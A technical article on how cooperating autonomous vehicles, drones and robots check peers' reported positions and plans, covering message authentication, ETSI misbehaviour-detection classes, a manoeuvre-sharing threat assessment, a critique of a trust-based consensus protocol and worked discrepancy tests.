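# Trust and reputation among cooperating autonomous agents: checking the plans and trajectories that peers report

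## What agents tell each other, and why they check it

Trust and reputation methods help an autonomous agent decide how far to rely on what another agent tells it. The agents may be cars on a motorway, drones over a city, robots in a warehouse or programs that share a task. No agent can observe everything, so they send each other messages about where they are and what they will do next. A message can be wrong even when it really comes from the agent named as its sender. Researchers study how the other agents can detect such messages and how they should respond.

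Here, a *peer* is another agent in the cooperating group, and a *report* is the information that peer sends about its own position, planned movement or purpose.

### What agents share

The engineering society SAE writes many of the vehicle industry's standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) lists three things vehicles may exchange: their state, such as position; their intent, such as a planned path; and proposals for a joint plan, such as a coordinated merge. Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry *agreement seeking cooperation* distinguishes the last two. Sharing intent means telling others "What I plan to do", while seeking agreement means telling them "What I want you to do".

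The word "intent" can mean either a trajectory or an intention. A *trajectory* is a list of positions, often with speeds, and the times at which the agent reaches them. An *intention* is the goal or manoeuvre behind the trajectory, such as yielding, merging or turning left. An observer with good sensors can measure whether a car reached the stated point at the stated time, but has to infer why the car slowed down. For example, a car that brakes before a junction may be about to yield or about to turn.

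State is the easiest of these to share, and vehicles with the right radio already share it. The North American basic safety message carries position, speed, heading and brake status ten times a second. Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2022) point out in *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* that it does not carry the sender's planned manoeuvre. (V2X, "vehicle to everything", refers to radio links between vehicles and their surroundings.) A separate service exists for sharing manoeuvres. Without a stated plan, the receiver has to guess what the sender will do in the next few seconds from its recent movement.

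### How much a shared plan helps

Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, measured the drawbacks of guessing what other vehicles will do. They simulated a 5 km motorway with three lanes in each direction and four cars to every truck. When another vehicle blocks a lane change, the vehicle trying to move over calculates whether the change would succeed if the other braked gently, at 2 m/s² for one second, and then held its speed. If so, it sends a request. Once the other vehicle agrees, both carry out the manoeuvre, and the forecast has to hold until the lane change is complete. If traffic develops differently, the first vehicle usually abandons the change, and the second may have braked unnecessarily.

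The researchers compared two ways of making the forecast. The vehicle either assumed its nearest neighbours would keep their current speed or had the planned trajectories of the vehicles around it. They ran both on a clear road and on a road where a stationary vehicle blocked the right-hand lane.

| Road | Vehicles per km per lane | Successful changes, constant-speed forecast | Successful changes, shared plans |
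|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 15 | 57.3% | 85.2% |
| Clear | 25 | 41.0% | 79.1% |
| Right lane blocked | 15 | 55.3% | 84.6% |
| Right lane blocked | 25 | 47.3% | 78.9% |

The 41% looks doubtful because the paper also gives 5.1 successful and 5.2 failed coordinations per vehicle per hour for the same condition, a success rate of about 50%. The advantage of sharing would then be about 30 percentage points instead of 38, which is still large and in line with the other rows.

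More seriously, the shared-plan results are close to an upper bound. The researchers computed other vehicles' future paths with the same mobility models that moved them in the simulator, for all traffic up to 500 m ahead. The plans were therefore honest, and accurate except for errors caused by traffic beyond 500 m. Those errors account for most of the remaining failures. The comparison also favors sharing because the constant-speed forecast covered only the nearest vehicles, so part of the gain may come from looking further down the road. A constant-acceleration forecast did no better, but the study did not try a learned predictor, which might close some of the gap.

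So the experiment supports the claim that shared plans help a great deal if they are true, but it did not test how fast the benefit shrinks as plans become less accurate. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues describe how each vehicle uses its neighbours' plans to make its own and then broadcasts the result, which improves everybody's forecasts in turn. The same feedback can spread a mistake, because even an honest vehicle that plans around a false report will broadcast a plan based on it.

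### Authenticity and truth

Agents first check that a message comes from a member of the group and that nobody altered it on the way. The sender attaches a digital signature, a code computed from the message with a private key. Receivers verify the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from a trusted authority confirms that this key belongs to a member.

Authentication works very well against forgery. Sabet (2026), in *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation*, built a system in which drones broadcast their state and short-term plans ten times a second and send further messages when they need to agree on who yields or who lands first. Sabet installed it on six drones and used simulation to study traffic too dense to fly. One simulated test injected spoofed messages into traffic with a density of 50 aircraft per square kilometre. With authentication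 on, the receivers rejected 166,744 invalid messages and accepted none. With it off, under the same fault conditions, they accepted 163,874. When the fault was the replay of old messages, they rejected 161,082 and accepted none with authentication on, and accepted 159,170 with it off. An accepted forgery can do harm because it may cause a drone to act as if another has yielded, or as if the way is clear, when that is false.

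The zero covers only forged, replayed, reordered and duplicated messages. A receiver can catch all of these without knowing where the sender really is, because the signature fails, the sequence number repeats or the time stamp is too old. The test did not include a drone with good credentials that signs a false plan. Its signature would be valid, because a signature ties the content to the holder of a key whether or not the content is true.

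An *authenticated insider* is a group member with valid credentials that sends false content. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from an association of car and telecommunications companies, describes several ways this can happen. A thief may obtain a legitimate vehicle's certificate and private key. An attacker may alter the software of a legitimate device so that it changes the content before signing it. A device may also sign false data without any attack, because its sensor is broken. Medam (2026) likewise writes in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, an architecture proposal without experiments, that certificates keep outsiders from injecting acceptable messages but don't let a receiver tell whether the signed content is true.

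Monteuuis and colleagues call the result "authenticated-but-wrong data" and give an example from manoeuvre sharing. A vehicle negotiates separately with two others and sends both to the same place at the same time. Every message can carry a valid signature. To discover the conflict, either of the two vehicles would need another source of information, such as a camera or a third vehicle's messages.

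Every later step still depends on authentication. A record of a peer's reliability is useless if anyone can send messages in that peer's name, because a forger could exploit a good record or ruin it.

### How a report comes to be wrong

An agent that sends a false report may be faulty rather than malicious. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), a European standard, defines a misbehaving entity as a station that sends false or misleading messages using valid certificates, and a note to the definition includes both faulty and malicious stations. *CATS* (2025), a framework for filtering bad messages between vehicles, likewise covers vehicles that share bad data, whether on purpose or because a sensor has failed.

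Sensor trouble is the most ordinary cause of false reports. 5GAA mentions satellite positioning that fails in tunnels and cameras that miss objects in poor light. Working sensors can also mislead. *IPEK* (2026), a trust scheme for vehicle networks, models the chance that an honest vehicle misperceives an event on the road, which increases with the vehicle's distance from the event. Its designers included these errors so that the scheme would have to distinguish them from attacks.

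Delay can make a true report false. A car at 120 km/h covers about 8 m in a quarter of a second, so a position that was exact when the car sent it may be badly wrong by the time another car uses it. Sabet set a deadline of 250 milliseconds for messages between drones. Under the worst communication conditions in the study, about three quarters of messages missed that deadline even at the lowest density. The receivers still had a link to their neighbours, but much of the information they received was out of date. An agent that lowers its trust in a peer because of such delays is blaming the peer for a fault in the channel.

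Plans also change for good reasons. The manoeuvre-sharing service that Monteuuis and colleagues examined lets a vehicle cancel a manoeuvre already under way, and they give a flat tyre as an example. A planned trajectory describes what the agent currently expects to do, which is weaker than a promise, so Sabet's drones treat a neighbour's plan as advisory and let it expire after a short time. An honest peer that changes its mind should send a new plan, and whether it does so is useful evidence.

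Self-interest is harder to handle because the agent gains from the error. Monteuuis and colleagues describe a "rational" attacker, who seeks personal profit and is therefore more predictable in means and target. For instance, a car might exaggerate its speed so that others hold back and leave it a gap in traffic. The false report isn't intended to cause a crash, and most of the car's other reports may be accurate.

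In their scheme, a "malicious" attacker seeks no benefit and aims to harm the group or its members, regardless of the consequences. The attacker need not be the sender of the false report. 5GAA points out that an outsider can manipulate the environment, for example with counterfeit satellite signals, so that an honest vehicle computes the wrong position, signs it and broadcasts it.

A receiver often cannot tell these causes apart from a single message, and for the next second of driving it may not need to. If the reported position is 3 m off, the safe response is much the same whether the error comes from driving through a tunnel or from an attack. The cause matters more for later decisions. After a delayed message, the receiver needs a fresher one. After a sensor failure, it needs to be cautious until somebody repairs the sensor. After an attack, the group should perhaps expel the sender.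 Too much suspicion also does harm. 5GAA warns that other devices may drop a falsely accused device's messages, or the authorities may revoke its certificates.

### Trust scores, testimony and reputation

One message settles little, so agents keep records. A *trust score* is a number an agent keeps for one peer to summarise how reliable that peer's reports have been. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) shows a common way to build one. Each transmission from a neighbouring robot comes with a value between 0 and 1, representing the probability that the neighbour is trustworthy. A value of 1/2 carries no information. The receiving robot accumulates these values over time and uses the total to decide which neighbours to listen to. The method assumes that the values are independent from one moment to the next, which simplifies the mathematics. A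 sensor with a steady bias may well violate this assumption, because the same error recurs and is counted each time as new evidence.

An agent in an open system constantly meets strangers, and when it has too little experience of a peer, it can ask other agents. *Testimony* is what a third agent says about a peer's reliability, and *reputation* is a judgement of the peer that combines the records or testimony of several agents. Online markets also use reputation. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe systems in which the parties rate each other after a transaction, and the combined ratings help the next customer decide whether to deal with the same party. They add that ratings also give everyone a reason to behave well.

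Testimony can be wrong for the same reasons as any other message. In *Coping with inaccurate reputation sources*, Teacy, Patel and colleagues assume that self-interested agents may give false accounts of their dealings with others when they benefit from doing so. Their 2006 journal article on the same model, *TRAVOS*, gives particular attention to reputation information that may be inaccurate. An agent that asks more peers therefore gets more information but also has more sources to judge.

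These pieces fit together in a loop of five steps: check, compare, record, cost and threshold.

1. The agent checks the message as it arrives, including its signature, its age and whether its content is physically plausible.
2. It compares the report with its own *belief*, meaning its estimate of the peer's state or intention from sensors and predictions. The measured difference is the *discrepancy*. *Transparency* is the degree to which a peer's reports match what others can observe of it.
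3. It records the result, and the peer's trust score rises or falls.
4. When it next plans a path, doubt about the peer enters the calculation as a *trust cost*, a penalty that arises from dealing with that peer.
5. It may also adjust a threshold. The usual one is the *clearance margin*, the distance below which the planner penalises closeness to a peer. A limit that changes with the peer's record is an *adaptive threshold*.

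The agent then moves, observes the peer again and receives new reports, and the loop starts over.

### A running example with two robots

In *A Factor Graph Model of Trust for a Collaborative Multi-Agent System*, Akbari, Yuan and colleagues (2024) simulated four round robots, each 20 cm across, crossing a 5 m by 5 m area with no traffic signals. The robots share their trajectories and must stay at least 10 cm apart. A smaller version with two robots and invented movements is enough to work through the loop numerically.

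Robot B drives along a straight lane that robot A's path crosses. B sends A a correctly signed report of where it will be after each of the next four seconds. A later observes where B actually was at those times. All positions are distances along B's lane from the same starting point.

| Time | Position B reported | Position A observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 2 s | 2.0 m | 2.1 m |
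| 3 s | 3.0 m | 3.4 m |
| 4 s | 4.0 m | 4.8 m |

A's normal clearance margin is 0.10 m.

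## Checking a reported plan before it is carried out

Robot A can start testing robot B's plan as soon as it arrives. A can use the message itself, B's earlier messages, messages from other agents, a map and some idea of what a robot like B can physically do. This lets A reject a plan that is impossible or contradicts other information.

ETSI's misbehaviour reporting standard sorts such checks into five classes, according to what the receiver compares the message with.

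| Class | What the receiver compares the message with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed limits | A speed too high for that type of vehicle |
| 2 | Earlier messages of the same type from the same sender | A change of position that does not fit the reported speed |
| 3 | A map or other knowledge of the surroundings | A position inside a building |
| 4 | The receiver's own sensors | A position that radar contradicts |
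| 5 | The sender's messages of other types, or other senders' messages | Two vehicles that report the same position |

Class 4 requires the receiver to observe the peer. The other classes can work with only messages, a map and physical limits, so a receiver can often apply them before the peer has moved.

### Physical limits and maps

A trajectory gives the receiver more to check than a single position does. The distance between two points divided by the time between them gives a speed, and the change in speed over time gives an acceleration. Suppose a car reports that it will be 0, 30 and 70 m along the road at one-second intervals. The speeds are 30 and 40 m/s, or 108 and 144 km/h, and many cars can reach both. But going from one to the other in a second requires an acceleration of about 10 m/s², which is far beyond an ordinary car at that speed.

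Turns have similar limits. ETSI lists a curve too tight for the type of vehicle, and a change of heading that doesn't match the reported rate of turn. These examples concern messages about a vehicle's current state, but Monteuuis and colleagues expect some of the same detectors, such as the one for implausible speed, to work on manoeuvre messages too.

Legal limits are harder to apply than physical ones. Monteuuis and colleagues consider an attack in which a manoeuvre request gives a maximum speed of 200 km/h on a road where the limit is 130. A receiver can compare this speed with the limit on its map or with the average speed of the traffic around it. But an ambulance may have a good reason to exceed the limit, so a strict rule would flag honest emergency vehicles. When a vehicle warns others that it is an emergency vehicle, ETSI's example checks test whether its messages also declare a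 special vehicle and a light bar that is switched on. The sender sets those fields too, so the certificate is better evidence, because it can restrict which special fields its holder may use and the holder cannot change it.

A receiver can also use a map to detect a request to move into a lane that does not exist. The request gives the target lane as an offset, which the receiver checks against the number of lanes on its map. This check is only as reliable as the map. After roadworks, an honest vehicle may know about a temporary lane that the receiver's map lacks.

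A receiver can check a manoeuvre's times without a map. A manoeuvre can't end before it starts, and it shouldn't start before the sender wrote the message. Monteuuis and colleagues also suggest limiting the total duration, for instance to one minute, because an attacker could use a very long manoeuvre to stop anyone else from arranging one.

In the running example, B's reported positions imply a steady 1.0 m/s. If robots of this type can reach 1.5 m/s, the plan passes. B's actual movement never exceeded 1.4 m/s, so it would also have passed, and A can't use physical limits to determine which of the two to expect.

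### Conflicts between messages

A manoeuvre request assigns each participating vehicle a sub-manoeuvre, which specifies a stretch of road and a time. Two sub-manoeuvres conflict if they put different vehicles on the same stretch at the same time. Suppose one vehicle is assigned the middle lane between 1,200 and 1,250 m from second 3 to second 6, and another is assigned the same lane between 1,220 and 1,270 m from second 5 to second 8. Both would be entitled to the 30 m between 1,220 and 1,250 m from second 5 to second 6. If both sub-manoeuvres are in one request, any receiver can find the overlap.

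The overlap is much harder to find if an attacker splits it between two separate negotiations, because each request looks fine by itself. The manoeuvre-sharing service lets the requester broadcast a request, direct it at a group or send it to a single vehicle, and an attacker would avoid broadcasting. The two victims could still notice the conflict if each broadcast its new plan after agreeing. In the simulations by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, vehicles broadcast their plans whenever they changed significantly, and otherwise after about a second. That might be early enough for a slow merge, but a second is a long time if the manoeuvre is about to begin.

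A receiver can also compare a peer's manoeuvre message with its position messages, such as the basic safety message. As soon as the plan arrives, the receiver can check that the vehicle's width and length are the same in both and that the speeds are consistent. A plan that starts at 40 m/s is suspect if the latest position message gives 25 m/s. Once the manoeuvre begins, the position messages should match the plan.

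ETSI has defined comparisons of this kind, with numerical thresholds, for hazard warnings. An emergency braking warning is suspicious if the sender's last position message, sent no more than 500 milliseconds before the event, shows that it was accelerating. A report of a sudden drop in traffic speed is suspicious if the sender's next position message places it more than 600 m from the event. Thresholds for manoeuvre messages could take the same form, but someone would have to choose the values.

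Comparing the two messages reveals an error if a sensor feeds bad data into only one of them or an attacker alters only one. But the same vehicle writes both, so an attacker who controls all of its software can make them agree.

Checks that use only messages do make accusations easier to verify. ETSI requires a misbehaviour report to include the original signed messages, so the authority receiving it can repeat the check. The messages are generally sufficient evidence for classes 1, 2 and 5, but for the other classes the authority may also need the accuser's map data or sensor readings, which could be wrong. Even so, two position messages that put two vehicles in the same place prove only that at least one message is false.

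### The 2022 threat assessment

Monteuuis and colleagues took most of their examples from a threat assessment of SAE's manoeuvre-sharing standard, J3186. They rated each attack high, medium or low for how easily an attacker can reproduce it, how much harm it does and how hard it is to detect. The overall risk is the rating that at least two of these criteria share, or medium if all three differ. They identified 16 attacks and rated eight as high risk, one as medium and seven as low. The following selection shows the range.

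| Attack | Proposed check | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed far above the limit | Compare with the map, a camera or surrounding traffic | High |
| Overlapping sub-manoeuvres | Compare their times and places | High |
| Very long manoeuvre that blocks others | Limit the total duration | High |
| Refusal of every request | Count the refusals | High |
| Lane that does not exist | Count the lanes on the map or with a camera | Medium |
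| Plausible but false vehicle width | Compare with the sender's other messages | Low |
| Manoeuvre that ends before it starts | Compare the two times | Low |

A refusal contains no false content to check. A single refusal ends a negotiation, so one vehicle can block any manoeuvre that needs its agreement. Any one refusal may be reasonable, so only a pattern of them is evidence of misbehaviour. Monteuuis and colleagues suggest looking for repeated refusals within a short period, such as five seconds, or refusals aimed at one particular vehicle.

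The ratings are rough. The false-width attack scored high for reproducibility, low for harm and medium for detection, so it should be a medium risk under the assessment's own rule. Correcting this would make the totals eight, two and six. The harm ratings are also inconsistent. Refusing requests is rated as high harm because it makes traffic inefficient, but reporting a false width is rated as low harm even though it may cause a traffic jam, which is an example of medium harm on the rating scale.

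Monteuuis and colleagues rated many attacks as easy to detect because the attacker must sign the message and the authorities will eventually revoke the certificate. Revocation helps future victims, but not a vehicle that has already pulled into an occupied lane. The assessment was also a desk study, so it gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the proposed checks.

### Where the standards stand

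In 2022, detectors existed for position messages and hazard warnings, but Monteuuis and colleagues listed the specification for manoeuvre messages as missing. ETSI's Misbehaviour Reporting standard, TS 103 759, was first published in January 2023, and its current edition, from January 2026, still has no report format for manoeuvre messages. It defines formats for European and North American position messages, hazard warnings and observations that belong to no particular application. Manufacturers can write their own detectors, but the standard does not define what counts as a suspicious manoeuvre message or what evidence to send with an accusation.

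The manoeuvre messages have developed at different speeds in Europe and North America. SAE International published the first edition of J3186, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service*, in March 2023 and had not revised it by July 2025. Monteuuis and colleagues published their assessment four months before that edition, so they presumably worked from a draft. The standard makes sharing a planned trajectory optional.

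Europe has been slower to standardize manoeuvre coordination. ETSI published a preparatory study, *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study*, in April 2024. The standard that should follow it, TS 103 561, was at draft version 0.0.9 in January 2025. A year later, Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu still described it as ongoing in *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026). They had nevertheless built its messages into a prototype car with an automated motorway driving system. On a proving ground, the prototype slowed down to open a gap after another vehicle announced that it planned to cut in. So the negotiation works in real vehicles, at least between two that cooperate.

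The unfinished European standard may explain part of the delay, since it is hard to specify detectors for a message whose fields may still change. It doesn't explain why ETSI's format, which already covers the North American position message, has nothing for the North American manoeuvre message. Position messages have a similar gap. The newer European version may include the sender's future trajectory about once a second, but ETSI's list of example checks for position messages has none for that trajectory.

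### Comparing a forecast with the previous one

When an agent sends a new forecast every second, successive forecasts cover many of the same moments, so its peers can also check whether the forecasts agree. *Predictive & Trust-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Renganathan, Mondal and Tsourdos, 2025) bases its Anticipatory Distributed Coordination protocol on this idea.

The method is designed for agents that need to agree on a common value, such as the speed of a convoy. In ordinary averaging methods, each agent repeatedly moves its value towards those of its neighbours in the communication network. In this method, each agent also sends a forecast of its next T values, where T is the horizon, and its neighbours keep the forecast from one step earlier. If a message fails to arrive, they can use the stored forecast instead.

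The notation x(s | k) means a neighbour's value at time s according to the forecast that starts at time k. The receiver works through six steps.

1. **Trust radius.** For each time that both forecasts cover, it checks whether the neighbour's value has changed by no more than a chosen radius ε: |x(s | k) − x(s | k − 1)| ≤ ε.
2. **Discounted indicator.** Each time gets a score g(s | k). This is β^(s − k) if the check passes and 0 if it fails. The discount β is a number below 1, so the near future counts for more than the distant future.
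3. **Average over the horizon.** The neighbour's trust at time k is the sum of these scores divided by T − 1, the number of times that both forecasts cover.
4. **Commitment factor.** This is the plain average of all the trust values so far: c(k) = (trust at step 1 + … + trust at step k) / k.
5. **Weights.** The raw weight for each time is c(k) × g(s | k). The last time in the new forecast has nothing to be compared with, so it takes the score of the time before it. The receiver then divides the raw weights by their sum to normalise them.
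6. **Update.** For each time in its own forecast, the agent adds up weight × (neighbour's value − own value) over all its neighbours and adds the total to its own value. The result becomes its forecast for one step later.

For example, if an agent forecasts a speed of 1.0 m/s and gives a weight of 0.25 to its only neighbour's forecast of 1.4 m/s, it revises its own forecast to 1.1 m/s.

Robots A and B are not trying to agree on a position, since they would collide, but A can still use the first four steps to score B. One second after its first report, B sends a revised forecast. A uses a radius of 0.3 m and a discount of 0.9.

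| Time | First forecast | Revised forecast | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 0.0 m | 1 |
| 3 s | 3.0 m | 3.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.9 |
| 4 s | 4.0 m | 4.6 m | 0.6 m | 0 |

B's trust is (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.63. If B had repeated its first forecast exactly, it would have passed all three checks and its trust would have been (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.90. That is the highest score possible here, because the discount lowers the later scores even when the peer is perfectly consistent.

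The highest possible score also depends on the settings. With the same discount and a horizon of 15, the maximum is only 0.55. An agent that relies only on peers scoring above 0.6 would accept good peers with the short horizon and reject every peer with the long one. Dividing by the maximum easily corrects this, and gives B a score of 1.9 / 2.71 = 0.70.

Renganathan and colleagues use the same radius for the whole horizon and mention that it could shrink for more distant times. For honest agents it should probably grow instead, because an agent's forecast for ten seconds ahead changes more than its forecast for the next second.

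The commitment factor also takes earlier behaviour into account. If B scores 0.63 in the first comparison and 0.90 in the second, its commitment factor is 0.77. Old and new scores count equally, so the factor changes slowly once the record is long. A peer that scores 0.90 for 150 steps and then 0 for 50 steps still has a factor of 0.68. Many other ways of accumulating a record give recent behaviour more weight.

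### How the weights go wrong

In the formula as printed, the commitment factor has no effect on the weights, because the receiver multiplies all of a neighbour's scores by it and then divides by the sum of the results, so the factor cancels. For B's revised forecast, the scores are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the 0 is copied to the last time. The normalised weights are 0.53, 0.47, 0 and 0, whether B's commitment factor is 0.9 or 0.1.

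The formula also has the perverse effect that a neighbour can gain influence at one second by changing its forecast for another. If B had kept to its first forecast, its weights would have been 0.28, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.23. Its weights over the horizon always sum to 1, so changing its forecast for second 4 nearly doubles its influence at second 2. A neighbour that passed only the first check would get a weight of 1 at that point, and the receiver would replace its own value with the neighbour's. If a neighbour fails every check, the formula divides zero by zero.

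Renganathan and colleagues probably meant to divide by the sum over neighbours at each time. They write that the normalisation makes each row of their matrix (all the weights one agent gives out at one time) add up to one. With that correction, the commitment factor would matter. If two neighbours passed the same checks, one with a factor of 0.9 would count three times as much as one with 0.3.

### The simulation and the convergence proof

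Renganathan and colleagues simulated a connected network of 20 agents for 500 steps, with a horizon of 15, a trust radius of 3 and a discount of 0.99. They picked a quarter of the agents at random as adversaries. The adversaries updated their values randomly from step 150 to step 350 in one scenario, and behaved stubbornly from step 10 to step 100 in the other. The agents reached agreement in both scenarios, and Renganathan and colleagues report that the others lost trust in the adversaries during the attacks.

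This is weak evidence that the trust scores helped. The attacks stopped with 150 steps left in the first scenario and 400 in the second. Once every agent behaved normally again, ordinary averaging on a connected network would also tend to bring them together, and the paper doesn't compare the protocol with ordinary averaging. A better measure would be how far the adversaries moved the final value, because an attack has still worked if the whole group agrees perfectly on 8 when the honest agents would otherwise have settled on 5.

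The paper also includes a proof that the agents converge, in which disagreement is measured as the sum of squared differences between neighbours and argued never to rise. The proof assumes that the weights are symmetric, so that A gives B the same weight as B gives A, but normalising each agent's weights doesn't generally produce this symmetry. For example, if three agents in a line all trust each other fully and include themselves in the average, an agent at one end gives its only neighbour a weight of 1/2, while the middle agent gives each of its two neighbours 1/3. Trust can also differ by direction, since each agent scores the other's forecasts.

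The argument fails even when the weights are symmetric. If the three agents in the line have the values 1, 0 and −1, the squared differences between neighbours are both 1, so the disagreement is 2. If the first two then average their values while the third, which gives its neighbour no weight, keeps its own, the new values are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The squared differences are now 0 and 2.25, so the disagreement has risen to 2.25. These weights are symmetric, none is negative and each agent's weights add up to one, so they meet every condition of the lemma. The proof is right that averaging brings the values closer to their overall mean, but wrong that the differences between neighbours must therefore shrink as well.

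A total that never rises and can't fall below zero must settle at some value, but the agents agree only if that value is zero, which isn't guaranteed. If the agents in the middle of a network stop trusting each other, the two halves may settle on different values even though the communication links between them still work. The theorem also covers only trust radii between 0 and 1, while the simulation used a radius of 3.

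The protocol may still work in practice. Averaging with unequal weights usually leads to agreement if every agent keeps some weight on its own value and enough links between the agents keep a weight well above zero. But a trust mechanism can break the second condition when it cuts weights to zero, so a sound proof would have to address that case.

### Honest changes and consistent lies

The check in step 1 compares a neighbour's forecast only with that neighbour's previous forecast, so it measures how stable the forecasts are. An honest agent's forecasts can be unstable for good reasons.

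Suppose B detects a box in its lane and decides to stop at 2.3 m. It immediately sends an honest new forecast of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.3 m for seconds 2, 3 and 4. The changes from the previous forecast are 0, 0.7 and 1.7 m, so only the first check passes and B's trust is 1/3. A needs this update to plan safely, but B loses trust for sending it. Designers who wanted to protect B's score would have a reason to delay or omit such updates.

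A low score is still useful to A if A interprets it correctly. If B's forecasts keep changing, A shouldn't rely heavily on what B expects to do four seconds from now, even if B is honest. But the score gives no grounds for reporting B as an attacker.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose B intends from the start to speed up and reach 4.8 m at second 4, but keeps forecasting 4.0 m. Its forecasts never change, so it gets the maximum of 0.90. An agent that wanted to pull a whole group towards its own value could likewise hold that value and forecast it truthfully, and the others would keep moving towards it.

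Renganathan and colleagues report that agents in their simulation easily lost trust in stubborn neighbours. This is puzzling, because by their formula a neighbour that holds its value and forecasts that it will keep doing so should pass every check. The explanation may be that they describe a trustworthy neighbour in the text as one that stays close to the *receiving* agent's values. A stubborn agent would fail that test, but so would an honest agent that has good reason to disagree. The stubborn agents in the simulation may also have held their values while their forecasts kept changing.

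B can also pass the check while changing its forecast, because the radius limits each change separately. For example, B can move its forecast for second 4 from 4.0 to 4.3, then to 4.6 and finally to 4.8 m. The total shift is 0.8 m, eight times A's normal clearance margin. A could limit this by also comparing each forecast with the oldest one it has stored for the same moment, but that would penalise honest changes of plan even more. It also wouldn't catch B if B falsely kept forecasting 4.0 m. To catch that lie, A has to compare the forecast with where B actually goes.

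## Comparing a report with what the peer does

Once robot B starts moving, robot A can compare B's forecast with its own observations. *Physics Joins AI*, by Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, shows how evidence from outside the messages can help. It uses VeReMi, a public collection of simulated messages between cars in Luxembourg. One type of faulty car keeps driving but reports a fixed position and a speed of zero. Its messages are consistent with each other and look like those of a parked car, so a detector that predicted each message from the previous one found nothing wrong. The researchers could detect the car only after adding a rough limit on radio range, because receivers were still picking up its signal more than 220 m from its reported position.

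### Matching times, places and forecasts

A must compare positions for the same moment. If A's camera takes a picture at 2.9 s, A should compare B's position in the picture with the position B's report implies for 2.9 s, which is 2.9 m. An uncorrected difference of 0.1 s between A's and B's clocks would add an error of about 0.1 m, as large as A's normal clearance margin.

Both positions must also use the same coordinates. A's camera measures B's distance and direction from A, so A has to combine these with its own position and heading. If A's heading is off by 2°, a robot 3 m away appears about 0.10 m from its true position. The two positions can differ by another 0.10 m if B is 20 cm across and reports the position of its centre, while A measures B's near edge.

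When A sees several robots, it also has to decide which one sent which report. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025), a central computer corrects each agent's observations for that agent's position and heading, then pairs up observations of the same object, for instance by how much their outlines overlap. Pairing by closeness is standard, but it can hide a false report if another robot is near the false position.

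Finally, A has to choose which forecast to test. In *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026), vehicles broadcast their planned motion every 0.05 s. If a plan arrives late, the receiver skips the part that has already passed and uses the rest. This corrects for the delay, but the sender may have replanned since. A should therefore compare each observation with the newest forecast B had sent by then. It can test older forecasts separately to learn how far ahead B's plans are usable.

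### Forming an independent belief

One measurement is noisy, so A normally combines several into a belief. A common method is the Kalman filter, which repeats two steps. It predicts the peer's current position from its last estimated position and speed, then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. The size of the correction depends on the expected errors:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = prediction variance / (prediction variance + measurement variance).

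The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which describes the typical size of an error. Suppose the filter predicts that a car is at 10.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and radar puts it at 10.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. K is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8, so the new estimate is 10.4 m. The radar reading gets more weight because its expected error is smaller.

A must leave B's report out of this calculation, or it will partly compare the report with itself. At second 4, B reported 4.0 m and A observed 4.8 m. If A averaged the two to form its belief, it would get 4.4 m, and the discrepancy would shrink from 0.8 m to 0.4 m.

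### Dividing the discrepancy by the expected error

A discrepancy of 0.4 m means little for a drone that A can locate only to within a metre, but a lot for a robot under a good camera. A therefore divides the discrepancy by its expected error and squares the result:

squared normalised error = (report − belief)² / σ².

Here σ is the combined standard deviation of everything that could make an honest report differ from A's belief. If A's measurements have a standard deviation of 0.08 m and an honest robot strays from its plan by a standard deviation of 0.06 m, the variances add up to 0.0064 + 0.0036 = 0.01 m², so σ is 0.1 m. Adding the variances assumes that the two errors are independent.

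If the errors also follow a normal distribution, an honest peer's squared normalised error is below 3.84 in 95% of checks, so A can use 3.84 as its limit.

| Time | Reported | Observed | Discrepancy | Squared normalised error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.0 m | 0 | Pass |
| 2 s | 2.0 m | 2.1 m | 0.1 m | 1 | Pass |
| 3 s | 3.0 m | 3.4 m | 0.4 m | 16 | Fail |
| 4 s | 4.0 m | 4.8 m | 0.8 m | 64 | Fail |

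In two dimensions, A replaces σ² with a covariance matrix, which describes how large the errors are in each direction and how they are related. The result is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and its 95% limit is 5.99. Whether an error is suspicious often depends on its direction. A single camera measures direction well but distance badly, so an error of 0.3 m along its line of sight may be ordinary while the same error across it is suspicious.

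The result depends heavily on σ, and a constant value is hard to justify because an honest robot's position is easier to predict one second ahead than four. If σ grew by 0.1 m for each second ahead, the squared errors would be 0, 0.25, 1.8 and 4.0, and B would narrowly fail only the last check. The 95% figure is meaningful only if the designer has measured how far honest robots stray from their plans.

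*Secure Tracking in Sensor Networks using Adaptive Extended Kalman Filter* (2012) applies the Mahalanobis distance to sensors that may be malicious, but estimates the expected error from the last ten measurements instead. This lets the limit adapt to changing conditions. But if A took σ from B's own recent errors, B could widen the limit by reporting carelessly for a while, then report a larger falsehood without exceeding it.

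### False alarms and late detection

With a 95% limit, an honest peer fails one check in 20, so at ten checks a second A would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. Raising the limit to 9, or three standard deviations, reduces false alarms to about one every 37 seconds. B would still fail at seconds 3 and 4, but A would tolerate discrepancies of up to 0.30 m instead of 0.20 m.

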